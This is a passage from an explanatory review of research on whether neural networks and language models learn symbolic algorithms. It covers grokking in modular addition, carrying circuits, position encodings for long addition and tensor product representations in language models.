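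They also ran the trained network ten times on each instruction and found that its performance was uneven. On its three worst episodes, it got 41, 52 and 54 per cent right. In the worst episode, one invented word meant "twice" and another meant "thrice", and the network often treated the first as the second. The only study example of the first word also contained the second, but a careful reader could have told them apart. The network also accepted no more than 10 words and produced no more than 8 symbols, so it could not show unlimited generality.

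Three bad episodes out of 200 show that the network's skill is unreliable, but not that the network lacks it. Woydt and colleagues also make clear that a training method that reliably produced compositional abilities would count against Fodor and Pylyshyn. One network with those abilities would not, because Fodor and Pylyshyn never said that such a network was impossible.

### The cost of combining known steps

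Someone who can add and multiply by a single digit needs only a little more instruction to do long multiplication. *Limits of Transformer Language Models on Learning to Compose Algorithms* (Thomm, Camposampiero and colleagues, 2024) measured how much extra training a transformer needs to combine component skills in this way. The researchers trained small models from scratch on a task and its component skills together, and counted how many examples the task and each skill required.

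In one task, the model starts from a word in a list, finds the word that begins with the first one's last two letters, and continues the chain from there. For each word it finds, it outputs that word's right-hand neighbour in the list. The model learned all the component skills, which included copying a list, copying it backwards and following a chain. But it needed about a million examples for the full task, roughly ten times as many as for all the component skills together. Training on the components gave it no significant advantage over a model trained only on the full task. A simple search program that was given the components as building blocks learned the full task from one example.

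The other three tasks showed the same pattern. Multiplication required more examples than single-digit multiplication and addition combined. Variables and rules would make it easy to reuse parts already learned, but the researchers concluded that the models were probably learning each task anew instead.

One reply is that these models, like those of Marcus and the SCAN study, started from random weights, whereas a language model has already trained on a vast amount of text when it is given a new task. Griffiths and colleagues argue that pretraining can give a network entirely different inductive biases (tendencies to prefer some of the solutions that fit its data over others) from those it starts with, including a preference for solutions that look like rules. A network that has seen a great deal of copying might treat Marcus's even numbers as examples of copying, as people do. His experiment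 with reversed numbers does not rule this out, because the earlier training covered only one function. In Lake and Baroni's later study, practice on many different languages changed how the network treated a new one.

Thomm and colleagues also tested pretrained models on the word-chain task. GPT-4 and Google's Gemini-Pro solved none of the standard problems, even with a description, worked examples and instructions to reason step by step. OpenAI's o1-preview, which had further training in written reasoning, solved 70 per cent when it had a description and could write out its steps. These models all date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores don't show what current models can do. The finding about the number of examples is also limited, because it comes from small models trained from scratch.

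Griffiths and colleagues note that people need perhaps 10 million to 100 million words to learn a language, orders of magnitude fewer than language models need in pretraining. A defender of rules can argue that a learner with built-in variables would need less text. But this argument is about efficiency and doesn't settle what the model has learned by the end of training.

### Putting the rules in a program

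Many who hold this view now favour hybrid systems, which combine a neural network with explicit symbolic machinery. In the 1990s, Marcus defended a hybrid account of the English past tense, in which a rule adds "-ed" to any verb stem and a network-like memory supplies irregular forms such as "sang". He has since extended the idea to language models. Woydt and colleagues also recommend hybrids, though they consider training language models to reason in steps an important advance.

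The cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum proposes using a language model to translate a question into a probabilistic program, which describes possible situations and how likely each one is. The program then works out what follows from the evidence. The language model could be much smaller than today's, because it would have to understand language but not do the reasoning. Tenenbaum (2026), in *Language Is Not All You Need*, motivates this proposal with the uneven abilities of models that learn everything from text. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 got a perfect score on the AIME, a difficult American school mathematics contest, but less than 75 per cent on a contest for eight- to ten-year-olds. These results show that the model was unreliable, but not that a lack of symbols was the cause.

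A language model that can write and run code is a hybrid in this sense. If it passes 478 + 356 to a computer, the answer comes from an exact algorithm that uses real variables. If we apply Marcus's reasoning about the moving copying unit, the system's generality comes from its symbolic part. Its success therefore supports the claim that generality needs rules somewhere, but doesn't show whether the network could have added the numbers alone.

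Letting a model write code also doesn't ensure that it chooses the right procedure. When Thomm and colleagues let GPT-4 write programs for the word-chain task, its code always ran, but only 2 of the 20 answers they examined were correct. GPT-4 never tested its program on the solved example in the prompt. Frieder's 2026 system for ARC does test its programs before using them, so the failure to test was a weakness of an older model, not of the approach.

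If every network that generalises fully counts as a symbol system, no network could ever refute the view. Marcus saw this problem and proposed that a network implements a symbolic algorithm if the two make the same predictions and their intermediate states correspond. To count as implementing symbolic addition, a network would need internal states that match the digits and carries of the symbolic method. Finding such states would support his claim that full generality needs variables. But if the network had acquired them through ordinary training, that would count against his further claim that the machinery for variables has to be built in from the start.

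## The view that networks can learn algorithms of their own

Some small networks acquire such states through ordinary training. Researchers train a network on one arithmetic task, work out its procedure from its weights, and check their account with causal interventions. In the best-studied case, the network learned an exact procedure that nobody programmed and that is very different from the arithmetic taught in school.

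### Adding on a circle

Modular addition wraps round like a clock, on which three hours after 10 is 1. To add modulo 113, one adds the numbers as usual, divides by 113 and keeps the remainder. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to do this. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 112 and tested it on the rest. Each number was a single arbitrary token, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4.

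The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on the others. Its accuracy on unseen pairs climbed to nearly 100 per cent only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking. A memorised table would not have covered the 8,900 or so unseen pairs, so the network must have learned something that also worked on them.

Nanda and colleagues found that the network places the numbers around a circle and adds two numbers by adding their angles. On a circle of frequency *k*, the number *a* sits at the angle 2π*ka*/113. The network stores the cosine and sine of this angle, not the angle itself, so it combines two numbers with the identities from school trigonometry:

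$$\cos(\alpha+\beta)=\cos\alpha\cos\beta-\sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

$$\sin(\alpha+\beta)=\sin\alpha\cos\beta+\cos\alpha\sin\beta$$

It then gives every possible answer *c* a score, which is close to a weighted sum over its circles of

$$\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right)$$

Each of these terms reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the correct answer.

With a modulus of 7, for example, 5 + 4 is 9, which leaves a remainder of 2. When *k* = 1, each number is 51.4° further round the circle than the last, so 5 sits at 257.1° and 4 at 205.7°. Their cosines are −0.22 and −0.90, and their sines are −0.97 and −0.43. The first identity gives 0.20 − 0.42 = −0.22 and the second gives 0.97. These are the cosine and sine of 102.9°, the position of 2. The table shows the scores for all seven answers on this circle and on another with *k* = 2.

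| Answer | Circle with *k* = 1 | Circle with *k* = 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

On the first circle, the correct answer leads its neighbours by only 0.38. The second circle puts those neighbours further away, and the lead grows to 1.60. The network that added modulo 113 used five circles, with *k* equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

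The evidence for this account includes causal interventions. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores made the predictions much worse, while keeping only those five cut the error by 70 per cent. The researchers also replaced the activity of 433 of the network's 512 hidden units with values calculated from trigonometric formulas, and its accuracy did not change.

They also followed the procedure as it formed. For the first 1,400 passes, the network only memorised. The circles developed between then and about pass 9,400, while accuracy on unseen pairs hardly moved. The memorised answers then faded, and accuracy jumped only after that. The cause was weight decay, a standard setting that steadily shrinks the weights during training. It favours the circles because they produce the same answers as the memorised table with smaller weights. Without weight decay or something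 similar, the network never generalised. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of this field, describes grokking as a competition between a memorising and a generalising circuit. That explanation correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that has generalised returns to memorising when trained further on too little data.

So a network can replace what it has memorised with a procedure. The procedure that Nanda and colleagues' network learned is an algorithm for a finite range of 113 numbers, all of which appeared in training. The network never had to handle a symbol it had not seen, which is where Marcus's copying network failed.

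### Clocks, pizzas and a possible common form

Other networks solve the same task differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add modulo 59. A standard transformer added angles as Nanda and colleagues had described, a method Zhong and colleagues call the clock. When they fixed the attention so it could not vary with the input, the network usually took the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle, then worked out which slice of the circle the midpoint fell in. They call this method the pizza.

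For 5 + 4 modulo 7, the midpoint lies in the direction of 4.5 steps around the circle, and doubling that angle gives 9 steps, which is the same position as 2. The clock method requires multiplying values from the two inputs, which attention can do, while the pizza method requires only an absolute value, which simple units can compute. Some networks with intermediate designs used both methods at once.

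The pizza method fails when two numbers lie opposite each other on the circle. On a clock face, the midpoints of 1 and 7, of 2 and 8, and of 3 and 9 are all at the centre, although the three sums differ. Networks compensate by using several circles, because numbers that are opposite on one need not be opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues restricted a pizza network to one circle, it got 32.8 per cent of sums right, and with three it got 91.4 per cent. A single pizza circle is therefore a heuristic, but enough circles together can give the right answer for every pair. The line between a set of heuristics and an algorithm is thus less sharp than sceptics assume.

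A formula can fit a network's outputs well even if the network uses a different method. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) shows that the functions behind the clock algorithm account for 81 per cent of the variation in the scores of an artificial version of the pizza algorithm. A better test is whether a network's confidence depends on how far apart the two numbers being added are, as it should if the network uses the pizza algorithm.

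McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, by which a whole number below 91 can be identified from its remainders on division by 7 and 13. If dividing by 7 leaves 3, the number could be 3, 10, 17 and so on. If dividing by 13 leaves 10, it could be 10, 23, 36 and so on, and only 10 is on both lists. A network's circles narrow down the answer in a similar way, but less strictly. Each circle favours a group of answers that lie close together on it, and only the correct answer belongs to every group. McCracken and colleagues found this pattern in transformers and simpler networks with one to four layers, and the number of circles grew only with the logarithm of the modulus.

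Whether this makes them the same algorithm depends on how abstractly we describe them. Two programs, for example, can carry out the same search with different data structures. Marcus's test is whether the intermediate states match, so the clock and the pizza count as one algorithm only if we ignore the differences between their intermediate states.

The circles appear in many networks. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same products of sines and cosines in a network that receives images of two numbers and generates an image of their sum. According to *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), the random starting weights determine which frequencies a network learns. But training does not always produce the circles. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026)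 proves that a network with a single unit need not settle on one frequency.

### Carrying in ordinary addition

In the modular task, each number is one token and nothing carries from column to column. Cascading carries are the hard part of ordinary addition. An earlier one-layer model got about 99 per cent of five-digit sums right but failed on cases like 77778 + 22222, where one carry sets off four more.

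Quirke, Neo and Barez (2025), in *Arithmetic in Transformers Explained*, studied 44 small transformers trained on addition, subtraction or both, with numbers of 5 to 15 digits. The two-layer models that only added had all learned the same way of handling cascades. They sort each column by the total of its two digits:

- A total of 10 or more always produces a carry.
- A total of 8 or less never does.
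- A total of 9 produces a carry only if one arrives from the right.

In 446 + 554, the ones column totals 10 and carries. The tens and hundreds columns each total 9, so they pass the carry on, and the answer begins with 1. In 445 + 554, all three columns total 9 and nothing carries, so the answer is 999. The network works this out before it writes the first digit, using the same facts as the school method in a different order.

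Quirke and colleagues confirmed the role of each component by replacing its output with the average over many sums and checking which answers went wrong. The five-digit model they studied in most detail relied on only 36 components. Models for numbers of up to 13 digits got more than 99.999 per cent of sums right, and models for longer numbers were less accurate. Long cascades are rare among random sums, so the researchers added more examples of them to the training data.

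They then copied the weights of an adding network into a larger one and trained the larger one on subtraction as well. The new network used some of the addition circuits for both operations, and most networks made this way added and subtracted very accurately. Networks can evidently reuse circuits, though the researchers had put the addition circuits in place themselves. In Thomm and colleagues' experiments, however, training on component skills gave no significant advantage on the full task.

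In *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, Kruthoff (2024) located the steps of carrying in two-layer transformers that add three-digit numbers. The first layer adds the digits in each column, and the second determines where a carry is due and then adds it. When Kruthoff switched off the last component of the second layer, most digits that needed no carry were still right. Where a carry was due, between 86 and 100 per cent of the digits were exactly one too low, as one would expect if the procedure had lost its final step.

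However, these networks could not add longer numbers until Kruthoff included a few longer sums in their training or trained them further. Kruthoff notes that, for this reason, "algorithm" is not strictly the right word. By the definition used here, the networks do have an algorithm, but it only covers three-digit numbers. A network that can carry across three columns may have learned to do so separately for each column.

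### Number order, layout and position

A network can add numbers longer than any in its training only if it treats the extra digit columns like the ones it trained on. Several design choices affect whether it does.

Addition is easier to learn when numbers are written with the ones digit first, so that 478 + 356 = 834 becomes 874 + 653 = 438. Each digit of the answer then depends only on one column and the carry from the previous column. Many researchers use this format, but McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, report that standard transformers still struggle with it after several million examples. They argue that the main obstacle is lining up the columns.

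An earlier remedy was to write a label beside every digit, as in a8b7c4 + a6b5c3 = a4b3c8, so that the network could match digits that shared a label. This helped, but unreliably. Models that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training examples ranged from nearly perfect on 100-digit sums to 0 per cent accuracy on 90-digit ones.

McLeish and colleagues put the same information into the position code, the set of values a transformer uses to locate each token. An ordinary position code counts from the start of the text, so the tens digits of the two numbers get different positions, and the gap between them changes with the length of the first number. Their version, called Abacus Embeddings, restarts the count at each number, so the two tens digits always share a position. During training, the count starts at a random point between 1 and 100, so the network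 practises with high positions even when the numbers are short.

The researchers trained transformers to add numbers of up to 20 digits. On numbers of up to 100 digits, a standard transformer with Abacus Embeddings, which label each digit by its position in the number, got 92.9 per cent of sums right. Accuracy rose to 99.1 per cent in a version that ran the same layers repeatedly and gave them the original input each time. Repeating the layers suits long addition, which repeats one step. The best models worked at 120 digits, six times the training length, compared with a previous record of two and a half times. Starting the position labels at a random number during training extends the range, but the network can't use positions that did not appear in training. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) still describes ordinary transformers as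 struggling to add longer binary numbers without such labels.

The layout of the input can determine whether a network learns to add. *NCPU* (2026) describes a network of cells on a grid that learned to add two eight-bit numbers in about 5,100 training steps when the numbers were side by side in two columns. When both numbers were in a single column, none of ten runs succeeded within 20,000 steps.

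### Very small adders and multipliers

Once the columns line up, a network can add with very few parameters, which are its adjustable values. In AdderBoard, a contest that Dimitris Papailiopoulos set up in 2026, entrants try to build the transformer with the fewest parameters that can add two ten-digit numbers with at least 99 per cent accuracy. The contest began when two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, produced models with 6,080 and 1,644 parameters. Other entrants soon needed only a few hundred, and one model with 311 parameters reached 99.999 per cent accuracy.

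*MicroAdder* (Zarechnev, 2026) reduced the number of parameters to 57, and the model got all 10,010 test sums right. There are about 10²⁰ ordered pairs of ten-digit numbers, and 57 parameters cannot store a table of answers or enough examples to be useful. High accuracy in such a small network is therefore good evidence that it uses a procedure, although the test covers only a tiny sample of the pairs and no numbers with more than ten digits.

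Like Nanda and colleagues' network, Zarechnev's models got few whole sums right for much of their training and then improved abruptly. Their success depended on the training examples. With a slightly larger version, only about one run in ten succeeded. When Zarechnev filled the early training with sums that involve long chains of carries, all three runs succeeded.

Transformers with hand-set weights can be smaller still, and the contest lists one with ten parameters. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes an AI agent that took eight minutes to design a five-parameter transformer, which also passed every test. Models with hand-set weights show that a transformer can represent addition, but only the trained models show that it can learn to add.

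Multiplication has an equally small solution. In *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, Wei (2026) trained a network with 321 parameters on binary numbers of two to six digits. The network got every test product right at all lengths up to 4,096 binary digits (more than 1,200 decimal digits), which is 683 times the longest training length.

Wei's network works on a grid in which each cell starts with the product of one digit from each number. At every step, the values move diagonally towards the first column, where they add up. A cell in that column that holds 2 or more keeps the remainder after division by 2 and passes the carry to the next row. The network learned this rule, which involves only a cell and its immediate neighbours, and applies it to the whole grid until nothing changes. Rounding every cell to a whole number after each step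 removes small errors before they build up.

Test results alone can't show that a network is correct on every input. *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* (2025) recalls the Neural GPU, a 2015 network that could add random binary numbers of 2,000 digits but failed on highly regular numbers with only a few digits. In *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026), the same researchers, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, trained a network that reads one square of a grid at a time, writes a symbol there and moves to a neighbouring square. They trained it on 250 records of a program doing long addition with numbers of up to three digits. The records showed what the program read, wrote and did next, but not its internal states. The trained network correctly added 5,000-digit numbers, the longest they tried. They extracted a table of rules from the network and proved that the table performs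 addition correctly at any length. Their proof for the network itself rests on further assumptions, which they supported with experiments.

### How much the designers supplied

A sceptic can object that in these cases the designer did the hard part. Wei's grid already contains every product of two digits before the network starts. The network also receives a signal that shows whether each cell's value is odd or even, and its training data show the correct next state of the grid. Five other networks, including two transformers, had the same grid and training. All learned the single step perfectly but failed when they had to repeat it on larger grids. Wei takes this to show that multiplication is easy once the layout and the network suit it, but it equally shows that both had to be suitable.

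Marcus made a similar objection to the moving copying unit. Abacus Embeddings likewise supply the variable that long addition needs, "the digit in this column", and the network learns only how to use it. On this reading, the results support Marcus's claim that the machinery for variables has to be built in.

The objection has less force against the other networks. Nanda and colleagues gave theirs 113 arbitrary symbols, and the network learned their order, the circles and the way to combine them. Quirke and colleagues used ordinary transformers, and the main help they gave was extra practice with rare carries. So far, networks given little help have learned procedures for a fixed range of inputs, while those that extend to far longer numbers had column alignment or the repetition of a step built in. Children get similar help when a teacher shows them how to line up the columns, and nobody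 concludes from this that they can't add. The objection therefore counts more against the claim that networks discover a general procedure for addition unaided than against the claim that they can have one.

### Learning from the highest digit down

A network can also learn to reach correct answers in a way that no pupil would. In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to add four numbers below 1,000, such as 349 + 102 + 382 + 907 = 1740. The networks learned the thousands digit first, then the hundreds, the tens and finally the ones, the reverse of the order taught in school. When the researchers had the networks write the ones digit first, the networks still learned the digits in the same order and took longer overall.

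Zhao and colleagues attribute this to correlations in the training data. If the first number begins with 9, the total is likely to be larger, so the number's leading digit helps to predict the answer's leading digit. The first number's ones digit alone doesn't help to predict the answer's ones digit, because the other three numbers make all ten possibilities equally likely. It helps only if the carry is known. For example, if the ones column carries 3, its total is at least 30. If the first number ends in 3, the other three must then end in 9, and the answer ends in 0. On this account, a network can learn the lower digits only after it has begun to represent carries, which it does while learning the higher digits.

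To test the idea, the researchers replaced the thousands digit of every training answer with a random one. Even after hundreds of thousands of training steps, the networks mostly guessed the lower digits. They also failed to learn the lower digits when the answers were correct but training ignored the thousands digit. A pupil can learn to add the ones column without seeing the thousands, so these networks were not learning the school method column by column. A network ten times larger and a language model with about a billion weights learned the digits in the same order as the original networks, and adding written steps to the training did not produce the human order.

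This is good evidence that correlations guide learning, but the order in which a network learns doesn't show what procedure it ends up using. Nanda and colleagues' network, for example, began by memorising and ended with an algorithm. Zhao and colleagues measured only what their networks predicted and did not look for circuits.

Their sorting experiments give more direct evidence of what the networks learned. A transformer that sorted four numbers sometimes output numbers that were not in the list, combining the first digits of one listed number with the last digits of another. This happened in 6.6 per cent of cases when two digit positions gave opposite orders, and in 3.6 per cent when they gave the same order. A sorting algorithm only rearranges whole numbers, so it could not make this mistake. The researchers attribute it to interference between several partial skills that the network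 had learned at the same time. They call the combination of a non-human learning order and skills that fail to fit together "shattered compositionality".

### From small networks to language models

These networks show that training on examples can produce an exact procedure, which refutes step 1 of the sceptical argument as a claim about neural networks in general, but they don't show that a language model has learned one. Nanda and colleagues' network was trained only on the same few thousand sums, repeated thousands of times. In a language model's training data, arithmetic is scattered through other text, common sums appear far more often than rare ones, and digits are grouped into tokens that can hide the columns. A language model also has billions of weights, which leave ample room for memorised answers and heuristics, whereas a network with 57 parameters has almost none.

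Kruthoff looked for the same carrying steps in three language models with 7 billion weights each and found evidence for them, but described it as only suggestive. Large language models also contain number circles, but a circle is only one component of a procedure. Zhong and colleagues' pizza network got two thirds of its sums wrong when it had only a single circle.

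## The view that networks approximate symbol systems

A network that subtracts has to bind each number to its role, and number circles alone can't do this. The fourth view is that trained networks represent arrangements approximately as a symbol system does, although nobody built symbols into them.

### How a vector can hold an arrangement

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky described tensor product representations, a way for a neural network to store structured symbols. A structure consists of fillers, each paired with a role. In the string AB, the letter A fills the role "first" and B fills the role "second". Each filler and role has its own vector. Multiplying each number in a filler's vector by each number in its role's vector gives a table, called the tensor product of the two vectors. The sum of the tables for all the pairs represents the whole structure.

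Suppose that A is (1, 2) and B is (3, 1), and that the role "first" is (1, 1) and "second" is (1, −1). The two orders then have these codes:

$$\text{AB}:\;\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\2&2\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}3&-3\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}4&-2\\3&1\end{pmatrix}$$

$$\text{BA}:\;\begin{pmatrix}3&3\\1&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\2&-2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}4&2\\3&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

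The left-hand columns are the same because both equal A + B. The right-hand columns differ and encode the order of the letters. Half the sum of each row gives the first letter, which is (1, 2), or A, in the first table and (3, 1), or B, in the second, because the letter in the role "second" cancels out. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, note that this recovery, called unbinding, is exact as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others.

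A network could also distinguish AB from BA by learning an unrelated vector for each pair of symbol and position, such as "A-first" and "A-second". But then nothing it learned about A in one position would apply to A in the other. In a tensor product code, a 7 has the same filler vector in the tens column as in the hundreds column. Pierrehumbert holds that language models lack entries of this kind for words.

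### Replacing a network's code with a formula

Smolensky proposed these codes as something a designer could build. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (August 2026), McCoy and colleagues, Smolensky among them, tested whether ordinary networks arrive at them through training. Their formula for a network's code *E* is

$$E=W\Big(\sum_i f_i\otimes r_i\Big)+b$$

Here *f* is a filler vector, *r* is the vector of its role, and ⊗ is the tensor product. *W* turns the summed table into a vector of the right size and may stretch or rotate it, and *b* shifts it by a constant. These adjustments allow for superficial differences between codes, such as the difference between heights in metres and heights in feet.

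The simplest case was a small network that reverses lists of up to six letters. Its encoder turns the list into one vector, and its decoder writes out the reversed list from that vector. The researchers represented each list in the formula as a set of letters and their positions, and adjusted *f*, *r*, *W* and *b* until its output was as close as possible to the encoder's vectors. Then they gave the decoder the formula's vectors instead of the encoder's. In each of ten networks, the decoder still reversed at least 99.98 per cent of lists without error.

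The researchers had to choose the roles themselves, and the formula failed when they chose badly. Counting positions from both ends worked best. Counting only from the right did nearly as well, and counting only from the left did poorly, which makes sense for a network that reverses lists. Identifying each letter by its neighbours did worse than counting from both ends, even though it used 729 roles instead of 21, so the better fit wasn't due to having more adjustable numbers. In networks trained to sort letters alphabetically, where the original order is irrelevant, even a formula that ignored order worked reasonably well.

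### Seven language models

McCoy and colleagues next examined seven open language models: GPT-2-XL, Pythia-12b, Llama-3.1-8b, OLMo-2-13B, Gemma-3-27b, Qwen3-14b and GPT-OSS-20b. A language model has no single code for a sentence, so the researchers used the vector for the full stop, which can draw on all the words before it. For each model and layer, they trained a separate network, the reader, to reconstruct the sentence from that vector alone. On sentences like "The spy helped the poet", the reader made no errors with either the model's vectors or the formula's.

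With more complicated sentences, the reader did better on the formula's vectors than on the real ones, even though it had trained only on real ones. For the middle layer of GPT-OSS, its accuracy was 96 per cent on the formula's vectors and 71 per cent on the real ones. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the real vectors have the structure of a tensor product code with errors mixed in. On their account, the reader learned to rely on that structure, which the formula produces without the errors.

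However, the reader achieved the higher score, not GPT-OSS. The formula starts from the correct words in their correct positions, so it can restore details that the model's own vector has blurred or lost. The comparison is good evidence both that the vectors contain a symbol-like pattern and that GPT-OSS has only a degraded version of it. In a similar test with simpler sentences, Zhang and McCoy found that such formulas accounted for more than 60 per cent of the variation in the vectors of three language models, but left much unexplained.

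### Editing a sum and moving an adjective

A reader trained by researchers might use structure that the language model ignores. To rule this out, McCoy and colleagues gave GPT-OSS six tasks: short arithmetic problems, syllogisms, predicting the output of computer code, and three ways of rewriting an English sentence. At every layer, they replaced the model's vectors for the varying part of the input with vectors from the formula. GPT-OSS then answered almost as accurately as before. The largest drop was 2.4 percentage points, in arithmetic.

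They could also edit part of a code. Because the code is a sum, subtracting the vector for one filler in its role and adding the vector for another should change only that part of the structure. For example, they changed the 3 in −2 + 3 × −4 to an 8, which should change the answer from −14 to −34. Edits of this type worked 97.8 per cent of the time, and swapping the positions of two numbers worked equally often.

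Other edits moved an adjective to a different noun. The researchers gave GPT-OSS the sentence "The economists stopped the polite tourists" and changed the role of "polite" from describing the object to describing the subject. GPT-OSS then behaved as if it had read "The polite economists stopped the tourists". When the task was to change a sentence's tense, such edits succeeded 98 per cent of the time. The average success rate across all 31 types of edit was 90.3 per cent.

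These edits might have changed only a word's position in the sentence, not its grammatical role. McCoy and colleagues checked this with pairs of sentences in which "popular" had to move from fifth word to eighth. In "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian", this makes "popular" describe the verb's object, "librarian". In "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian", "popular" stops describing the object, "tutor". If only position mattered, the same edit would work for both sentences, but for these pairs each edit worked on its own kind of sentence and failed on the other. In sentences with clauses such as "who the professor stops", however, the wrong edit sometimes worked in more than half of cases. GPT-OSS therefore seems to represent grammatical roles, but not entirely separately from word order.

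The formula describes how GPT-OSS represents a problem such as 7 + −6 × 3. It doesn't describe how the network builds that representation or computes −11 from it. McCoy and colleagues compare their work to describing a complete feather without explaining how feathers grow. This is a serious gap for the dispute about addition, since an algorithm needs steps as well as something for the steps to work on.

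### Letters in new positions

A formula can match a network on familiar cases but not on others. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, simplified the internal vectors of transformers trained on nested brackets and on computer code. The simplified versions matched the originals closely on examples like those in training, but less closely on systematically different ones.

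A more specific worry about tensor products is that the formula can fit a network that has an unrelated vector for every pair. McCoy and colleagues built such a network, with random vectors for pairs like "A-first", and their formula matched it well. Some apparently strong evidence for binding has the same weakness. In small networks that copy or reverse lists of numbers, Zhang and McCoy found that the code for 2 1 7, minus the code for 3 1 0, plus the code for 3 5 0, is closest to the code for 2 5 7 in 99.2 per cent of such cases. This would happen with a tensor product code, because everything cancels except the change from 1 to 5 in second place, but the same terms would also cancel if "1-second" and "5-second" were unrelated vectors.

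McCoy and colleagues therefore withheld some pairs while fitting the formula. For example, the fitting data never had C in third position, though it had C elsewhere and other letters in third position. If the network binds letters to positions systematically, the formula can predict the code for the missing pair. If each pair has its own vector, it can't, and the best strategy is to assign the leftover letters to the leftover positions at random, which succeeds half the time with two withheld pairs and one time in six with three. On the network with random vectors for pairs, the formula failed completely on the withheld pairs.

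It did much better than this baseline at nearly every layer tested in the seven language models. It also did so for small networks, except one type of transformer trained to interleave letters, and for five of the six tasks with GPT-OSS.

Arithmetic was the exception. The researchers withheld 1, 2 and 3 from the first number in each problem, 4, 5 and 6 from the second, and 7, 8 and 9 from the third. In the runs they used to tune the method, with two unseen pairs, the formula's vectors led to the right answer 43 per cent of the time, below the 50 per cent baseline. Scores on the other five tasks were between 94 and 100 per cent.

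The failure has at least two possible causes. GPT-OSS may represent "7 as the third number" partly as a unit of its own, which would support the sceptics on exactly the task they care about. Or the formula may have been fitted to too little data, since there are only ten digits and three were left out in each position, while the sentence tasks involve many more words. We can't tell which from the high accuracy of edits to sums, because the formula used for those edits was fitted to every pair.

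In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) found shared parts in a different kind of network, a model trained on the board game Othello. Earlier work had shown that its vectors contain a separate direction for the state of each square. Lee and colleagues reconstructed these directions from one set of vectors for squares, another for colours, and a matrix that combines them. So a network's features can look separate and still have common components.

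### Why compositional codes may not generalise

If networks bind fillers to roles, they should handle familiar words in unfamiliar positions, but they often fail to. McCoy and colleagues cite networks that were trained on sentences where "hedgehog" was only ever the subject and that made errors when it was the object. They regard this as an unsolved puzzle about their own results.

They suggest that a network may form compositional codes only for combinations that appeared in its training. They illustrate this with word2vec, an early program that gives each word a vector. According to a well-known but disputed finding, its vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", is close to "queen". Word2vec is a lookup table, and its vectors have this structure only because training produced it. If "queen" had been missing from the training text, the sum would still point to the right place, but training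 would not have moved the vector for "queen" there.

In the test on unseen pairs, the researchers withheld the pairs from the formula, but the networks had already seen them in training. The test therefore shows that networks represent familiar combinations systematically. It is not evidence about Marcus's copying network, which had never seen a number ending in 1.

A second explanation concerns how networks use their codes. *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?* (2024) analyses simple models whose input describes both the separate parts and their combination. When such a model learns to add, it stores part of what it learns with each number and part with the particular pair. The part stored with the pair doesn't carry over to a new pair, so the model gets the new sum wrong. The paper calls this "memorization leak".

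Some codes would avoid the problem. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) proves that if an image-recognition network's vectors are an exact sum of one part per feature, examples of two combinations for each feature value are enough to handle all the rest. It also finds that this structure must be accurate and extend to combinations outside the training data, because being able to read each feature from the vectors is not enough. Approximate codes guarantee neither accuracy nor extension to new combinations.

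### Three positions on symbols

McCoy and colleagues place their results among three positions in cognitive science:

- **Eliminativism** holds that the success of neural networks lets us drop symbols from theories of thought. Symbolic descriptions are rough summaries of what a network does.
- **Implementationalism** holds that a network can behave like a symbol system only by implementing one. This is the position of Fodor and Pylyshyn and of Marcus.
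- **Limitivism** holds that networks approach symbol systems in the limit but in practice realise them only approximately. The limit might be unlimited training, size or numerical precision, or the absence of noise.

Limitivism goes back to Smolensky's *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988), and McCoy and colleagues think it is the view most likely to be correct. Edits to symbolic parts usually change behaviour as expected, which counts against eliminativism. About one edit in ten fails, and this is evidence against exact implementation, although some failures may come from the researchers' choice of roles rather than from GPT-OSS. The increase from 71 to 96 per cent is better evidence of inexactness, because the same reader received both sets of vectors.

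Smolensky compared symbolic accounts of the mind to classical mechanics and network accounts to quantum mechanics. Classical mechanics is not strictly true, but it works very well for planets. Whether an approximation is good enough depends on the task. Small errors matter in addition, because one mistaken carry can change every digit. Approximate codes can still give exact answers if the network corrects them as it goes. Wei's multiplying network does this by rounding after every step.

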